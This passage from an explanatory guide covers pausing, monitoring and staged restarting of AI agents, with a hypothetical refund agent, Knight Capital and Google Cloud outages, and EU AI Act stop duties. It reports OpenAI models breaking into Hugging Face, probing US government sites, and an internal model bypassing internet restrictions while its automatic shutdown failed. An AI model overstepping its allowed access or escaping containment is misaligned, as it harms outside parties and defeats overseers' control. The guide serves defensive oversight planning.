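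The two periods together allow up to an hour between the first sign and the pause. At the refund agent's rate of loss, an hour would cost $30,000. The retailer could adopt the same rule but would need a limit of a few minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen worrying behaviour as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to a faster response.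 The company has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied this incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well on the next incident.

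### Making the pause the default

Most alarms are still ambiguous after half an hour. OpenAI's rule is to pause the agent in these cases, whereas requiring proof of a fault would let it keep running. If "conclusively" means being 99% sure that an alarm is false, the agent must be paused whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. That threshold is reasonable when the possible loss is a break-in at another company.

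When pausing is the default, the engineer on duty also has to justify letting a training run continue. Otherwise, if she halts an expensive run on a suspicion, she may have to defend the halt to colleagues who lost a day's work. Toyota's car plants have long used a similar arrangement. When a worker pulls a cord to report a problem, the assembly line keeps moving to a fixed point, then stops unless a team leader has dealt with the problem by then.

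The 27 June alert might have ended differently under this rule, because staff would have had to show that nothing was wrong. But the alert might not have counted as severe enough to trigger the 30-minute limit.

Relying on people to pause an agent is still a weaker safeguard than pausing it automatically. On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI model bypassed its internet restrictions. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, five times the 30-minute limit, until someone stopped it by hand. Perhaps the responder assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. An alarm should therefore keep sounding after someone acknowledges it, until the system confirms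 that the agent has stopped acting or someone records a reason for letting it continue.

OpenAI aims to eventually make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. It has since described *Control Room*, a central system for stopping models that halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

A default pause lets anyone who can set off the alarm stop the work. A fraudster might send the refund agent a stream of suspicious messages just to disrupt the retailer. This is less rewarding if the automatic pause covers as little as possible, such as a single customer's session.

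### Who may pause

At a threshold of 2.5%, many people will know enough to decide on a pause. The retailer should let anyone on the customer-service team pause the refund agent without asking permission, and should not blame them for a false alarm. The duty list should name Maria and a deputy, so that someone can act when she is unavailable. Pausing every agent in the company costs much more than $500, so that decision could belong to two or three senior people, one of whom is always on call.

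The person who decides whether to pause an agent should not stand to lose personally from a pause. A sales director whose bonus depends on this week's orders will be inclined to believe that an alarm is false. The agent shouldn't decide either. It can request a pause, and software can grant the request immediately, but the agent's assurance that nothing is wrong is not a reason to let it continue.

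A company's leaders tend to make the decisions about larger pauses. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company paused training again in late September, for the second time in three months. According to TechSpot, that pause also covered evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. A responder on a night shift could not reasonably make a decision of that size, but could stop a single run while the leaders discuss a larger pause.

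### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its order-routing software ran out of control for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
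2. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so on the eighth server the marker still switched it on.
3. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. A change to the software in 2005 had broken that check, and Knight had not retested it.
4. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
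5. The market opened at 9:30. While handling 212 customer orders, the software sent out millions of its own and made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.
6. Staff searched for the cause while trading continued. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders carrying the marker then switched on Power Peg on those servers as well.

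Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by undoing the latest change, which was the new code. This is often the quickest way to fix a software fault, but it required a correct diagnosis, which they did not have. Disconnecting the servers from the exchanges would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff when a serious problem developed.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, although part of the loss came later, when it sold the shares. If disconnecting the servers for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business, a 1% chance of a real fault would have justified doing so.

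### Market rules and what carries over

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. Its market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block certain orders before they reach an exchange. The controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset limit on total credit or capital, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to its customers.

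The unwanted shares accumulated in a Knight account with a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

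Most of this also applies to AI agents. A cap in the payment service serves the same purpose as a pre-trade limit. The retailer should control that cap rather than rely on the company that supplies the agent. Knight's 97 emails also show that a warning works as a trigger only if it pauses the system or reaches someone whose job is to respond.

The comparison is weaker for actions that have no price or quantity. A broker can reject an order for a million shares by checking a number, but no such check can detect a false promise in an email to a customer. Controlling those actions depends more on delays, approval and people's reports.

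Exchanges also pause whole markets. In the United States, falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 share index each halt trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The gaps between these levels give traders time to think. In January 2016 China introduced a similar system with levels of only 5% and 7%. It closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. They acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before the next halt and so bring it closer. A fraudster who knows that the refund agent pauses at 20 refunds in five minutes may likewise rush to claim before the pause, or stay just below the limit, so the retailer should keep its exact limits private.

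### Stop duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these arrangements compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to bring them to a halt in a safe state. The refund agent would not be in a safe state if it left an order marked as refunded when no payment had been made, so the requirement is closer to the clean pause than to an abrupt shutdown.

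Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This is a fairly low standard that doesn't require proof of a fault. But the Act sets no deadline in minutes and doesn't require an automatic pause, so a company still has to choose its own triggers and thresholds.

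These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

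The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because handling refunds is not one of the listed uses. The payroll agent probably falls outside the list too if it only multiplies hours by wages. But if it also rates employees' performance to set their bonuses, the company will probably need a stop procedure, and a named person with the authority to use it, by December 2027.

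## Keeping the work going during a pause, and restarting

A pause stops the refund agent's mistakes, but customers keep writing, and some of their requests can't wait. The retailer has to decide in advance which work must continue and who will do it. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), optional advice for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, recommends having a business continuity plan before an agent's pilot begins. The plan should cover what might cause an outage, how staff will detect it and who does what.

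### The minimum service

Continuity planners set two limits for each task. The longest tolerable outage is how long the task can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the business can tolerate losing, measured in time. Planners also set a target time for restoring the task, called the recovery time objective, which should be shorter than the longest tolerable outage to leave a margin.

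If the retailer copies its refund records to another machine every 15 minutes, a crash can destroy up to 15 minutes of entries. At 50 refunds an hour, the retailer might then pay about 12 refunds twice. It can therefore tolerate almost no loss of refund records, whereas losing an hour of the agent's conversations would only be a nuisance.

| Task | Longest tolerable outage | What happens during a pause |
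|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order or correct its address | One hour, because the goods may leave | Staff do it by hand, before anything else |
| Tell a customer where a parcel is | A few hours | The customer uses the tracking page |
| Pay a refund | Two days | The website records the claim, and staff pay it when they have time |
| Ask customers whether they were satisfied | Weeks | Nobody does it |

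Suppose cancellations and address corrections make up 5% of the 2,000 daily requests. If they arrive evenly around the clock, that is about four an hour. One employee who handles five an hour could just keep up, so two are enough to run the minimum service and cope with a busy spell.

Staff can do this work only if they have their own logins and the other systems are running. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, the ticketing company Ventrata warned that web orders and payments might fail (*Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025). If the retailer's payment service went down in the same way, staff could only record claims and pay them later.

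### How fast the backlog grows

If the retailer wants staff to handle everything, it needs many more people. The number of requests waiting at the end of a pause is

backlog = (requests arriving per hour − requests staff complete per hour) × hours of pause

and the time the agent needs to clear them is

clearing time = backlog / (requests the agent completes per hour − requests arriving per hour)

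Two thousand requests spread over 24 hours is about 83 an hour. If ten employees together complete 50 an hour, a four-hour pause leaves about 133 requests waiting. If the agent then handles 200 an hour, it shortens the queue by 117 an hour and clears it in about 69 minutes. The last column of the table shows the backlog if all the day's requests arrive within twelve hours, at 167 an hour.

| Employees | Waiting after four hours, at 83 requests an hour | Time for the agent to clear them | Waiting after four hours, at 167 requests an hour |
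|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 333 | 2 h 51 min | 667 |
| 5 | 233 | 2 h | 567 |
| 10 | 133 | 1 h 9 min | 467 |
| 15 | 33 | 17 min | 367 |
| 17 | 0 | – | 327 |

Seventeen employees can keep up with the average flow, but the plan fails in a busy period. With ten employees, 467 requests are waiting after four hours, and the restarted agent reduces that backlog by only 33 an hour while new requests keep arriving. If the pause lasts from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. and customers stop writing at 8 p.m., the agent clears the backlog at about 10 p.m.

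Five requests an hour may also be optimistic. *Generative AI at Work* (2023) found that customer-support workers resolved about two requests an hour before they had AI assistance. Their conversations averaged 43 minutes, so the requests were probably harder than most refund claims. At two an hour, ten employees would leave about 253 requests waiting, nearly twice as many as planned. The retailer should time its own staff before relying on them.

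Staff also need to sort the queue by deadline. If they answer requests in order of arrival, a customer who writes near the end of the pause will have 133 people ahead of him. At 50 requests an hour, he will wait about 2 hours 40 minutes, and an order he wanted to cancel could have shipped by then.

For a long pause, a tested substitute model is more realistic than having people cover the work. When the US government's order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days, an agent that depended on it would have needed human cover day and night. Keeping ten people at work around the clock takes at least 30 people on eight-hour shifts, and about 14,400 requests would still have been waiting at the end.

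### Whether staff can still do the work

After a year of leaving refunds to an agent, employees may have forgotten how to handle them. The closest parallel is a firm that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machines. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines the case. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the accountants couldn't do the task without the software, which caused major problems for clients. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) concludes that growing reliance on automation makes workers and organisations complacent, and that workers and managers may not notice the loss of skill. One firm's experience isn't enough to tell how common this is, but the retailer could easily discover the same problem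 during a pause.

Research on pilots gives a better idea of which skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014), a NASA-led study, found that airline pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that this was true even of pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble working out which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures. Casner found that these problems were associated with how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. By analogy, the retailer's staff will probably remember how to enter a refund but may be worse at noticing that a claim doesn't match the order.

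The evidence from medicine is mixed. A Polish study examined the work of 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance for bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the share that found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cautions that the patients before and after differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

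A Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

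Short experiments more often find a loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a study of 1,222 people, those who lost access to AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the rest. The result is most relevant to new employees, who may never have learned to handle refunds without an agent. However, according to the paper, there is little evidence on how long such effects last.

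Workers can also learn from using AI. The support workers in *Generative AI at Work* continued to perform better during outages of their AI assistant, especially if they had used it for longer. But the assistant only made suggestions, and workers adopted 38% of them on average, so they were still doing the job themselves. The refund agent does the whole job, so the retailer's position is more like the accounting firm's.

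### Practice and its cost

The retailer could have each of its ten reserve employees handle real requests without the agent for two hours a month. At $25 an hour, this would cost $6,000 a year. The retailer would also learn how many requests each employee can complete. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, suggests encouraging people to try a problem before they get help. Employees should therefore decide each request before they see what the agent would have done.

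How often staff should practise depends partly on how much time they would have in an emergency. In October 2026 a Google data centre in the London region lost its main power supply, and its generators failed to start. The batteries ran out after about five minutes, before staff could switch to another supply. Google now has the site team practise its updated emergency procedure twice per shift, according to Google Cloud (2026). Refund staff would have hours, so a monthly session is probably enough.

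Keeping ten people idle around the clock, ready to take over during a pause, would cancel most of the retailer's saving from automation. At five requests an hour, staff would need 400 hours a day to handle 2,000 requests, so the agent saves about $3.65 million a year before its own running costs. The idle team would cost $2.19 million a year, or 60% of that saving.

It is much cheaper to train employees from other jobs to fill in during a pause. Suppose the retailer has four pauses a year, each lasting four hours. A missed urgent request costs it $60, mostly for shipping goods that are sent straight back, and any other delayed request costs $2 in repeat messages and lost goodwill.

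| Reserve | Cost a year | Loss avoided a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two employees with other jobs | $2,000 | $4,200 |
| Ten employees with other jobs | $10,000 | $5,500 |
| Ten employees kept idle around the clock | $2,190,000 | $5,500 |

The first two costs include practice and the hours staff spend away from their usual work. On these figures, the retailer should train two people to provide the minimum service and let other requests wait, because training the other eight would cost $8,000 more and avoid only $1,300 in further losses.

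However, a rare, long outage could change this calculation. Eighteen days without any service would delay 36,000 requests and cost about $176,000 at the same rates. One such outage every ten years would average $17,600 a year, nearly three times the expected loss from the four short pauses. The true cost would probably be higher, since a customer who waits two weeks for a refund may never return. This risk could justify training more than two people, but the retailer would still need the substitute model.

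### Before the agent restarts

Before restarting the agent, engineers should establish why it went wrong. If they can't, they can't confirm that the fault is gone, so the agent should not pay refunds by itself. It could still draft refunds for staff to pay.

The next step is reconciliation, which means comparing the agent's log with the records of the systems it used and resolving every difference. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend cross-checking agents' reports against system logs and preventing agents from writing to those logs. Ordinary software can do most of the comparison by matching order numbers and idempotency keys.

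| What the records contain | Likely explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The same refund in both | The payment went through | Check that the customer was entitled to it |
| A refund only in the agent's log | The customer is still waiting | Confirm that he is still owed the money, then pay under the original key |
| A refund only in the payment service | The confirmation got lost, or someone else used the agent's credential | Update the order, and investigate if there was no claim |
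| Different amounts | The agent recorded its request incorrectly, or something changed it on the way | Correct the order, then pay or recover the difference |

A refund can be wrong even when the records match. In the earlier example, where a fault paid 400 wrong refunds, all 400 could appear correctly in both places. Staff therefore also have to compare payments with customers' orders and claims. They should include refunds that colleagues paid by hand during the pause.

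The records should be repaired before the agent is restarted, because it will act on whatever they contain. If a fault has marked 30 orders as refunded when no refund was paid, the agent will refuse 30 customers who are owed money.

Some instructions will also be out of date. A customer who asked to cancel an order at 2 p.m. may have called at 3 p.m. to keep it, so software should remove requests that staff have already settled. After a suspected hijacking, engineers should also delete any notes the agent saved for later sessions. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so operators can return to one known to behave well. For the refund agent, this means restoring the model, prompt and tool settings together, because an old prompt may not work with a new tool.

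Finally, the retailer should revoke the old credentials and issue new ones, even if it has no evidence of theft. Someone may have copied a token into the logs while investigating the fault. The new credentials should carry only the permissions for the first stage of the restart, so the agent can't skip to a later one.

### Returning by stages

The agencies advise increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. The retailer could apply the same approach to a restart.

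| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up orders and answer questions | Staff check 100 answers and find no false statements |
| Drafts | Propose refunds for staff to pay | Staff check 100 drafts and find none wrong |
| Small limits | Pay refunds of up to $50, at most 20 an hour | Staff check 300 refunds and find none wrong, and all the records match |
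| Full scope | Work under its usual limits | Extra checks end after a week without an unexplained difference |

If staff find a wrong refund, the agent should go back a stage until someone has explained it.

The number of checks should depend on how much the agent could lose at the next stage. By the 3 / n rule from the tests of substitute models, the expected loss per hour after n checks without an error could be as high as

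refunds per hour × largest refund × 3 / n

After 100 good drafts, this comes to 20 × $50 × 3%, or $30 an hour. After 300 good refunds, at the full scope of 25 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, it is about $50 an hour. But refunds of $50 or less are weak evidence about larger ones, which may involve different products and more fraud, so the retailer could keep the larger refunds in draft for longer.

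A staged return also delays clearing the backlog. At 20 an hour, the agent takes 15 hours to issue 300 refunds, while about 25 new claims arrive every hour. The backlog will grow by about 75 claims in that time unless staff pay them, so the reserve employees can't all return to their usual jobs when the agent restarts. The 69-minute estimate applies only once the agent is back at full speed.

Not every pause needs all four stages. If the model vendor had a two-hour outage and the records match, the agent can probably restart with small limits and move to full scope within an hour. After a hijacking, it should begin in read-only mode.

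### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Even after engineers have fixed a fault, restarting everything at once can cause a second failure, as happened during Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report, which Ventrata reproduces in full, traces the outage to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota.

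On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers released it region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, so the gradual release didn't reveal the problem. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

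The new check had an emergency switch, which Google calls a "red button".

| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the switch |
| 25 minutes | The switch was ready |
| 40 minutes | The switch had reached every region, and recovery was under way |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control had recovered in us-central1, one of the largest regions |

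The switch worked, but us-central1 took up to two hours longer to recover. Many copies of Service Control restarted there with no random delay between attempts, so they all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to limit how quickly new copies started and send some of the traffic to other databases.

Google's preliminary statement gives somewhat different times, with the start at 10:49 a.m., recovery everywhere except us-central1 at 12:48 p.m., and the end at 1:49 p.m., according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). The difference may be because the full report's 2 hours 40 minutes applies to Service Control, while some products that depended on it took longer to recover. Customers also had their own backlogs. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that the company was still processing delayed jobs more than two hours after the outage began.

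The outage also took down the system behind Google's public status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too. The retailer should therefore keep its outage notices and alarms somewhere that doesn't depend on the systems they cover.

One of Google's planned remedies is to let requests through when a Service Control check fails. This makes sense for a quota check that would otherwise block everyone, but if the retailer's refund limit fails, payments should stop. Letting them through would remove the safeguard just when something has gone wrong.

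Google restarted more cautiously after the London power failure. Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m. on 20 October 2026, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed time to recover. Engineers held back services that would have slowed the recovery. After checking the storage, they began readmitting traffic at 11:45, gradually, so that waiting jobs could clear. The disruption lasted just over six hours, and some customers waited longer because engineers put preventing data loss first. The two outages had different causes, so comparing their lengths isn't a fair test of the two methods.

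The retailer can restart its agent gradually without much delay. If all five copies took up the 133 waiting requests within a minute, the order system would receive nearly 100 times its usual number of look-ups. At 200 requests an hour, the system would receive only about three look-ups a minute, and the queue would still clear in little more than an hour. The retailer could start one copy, check the order system and payment service for a few minutes, and then add the others one at a time.
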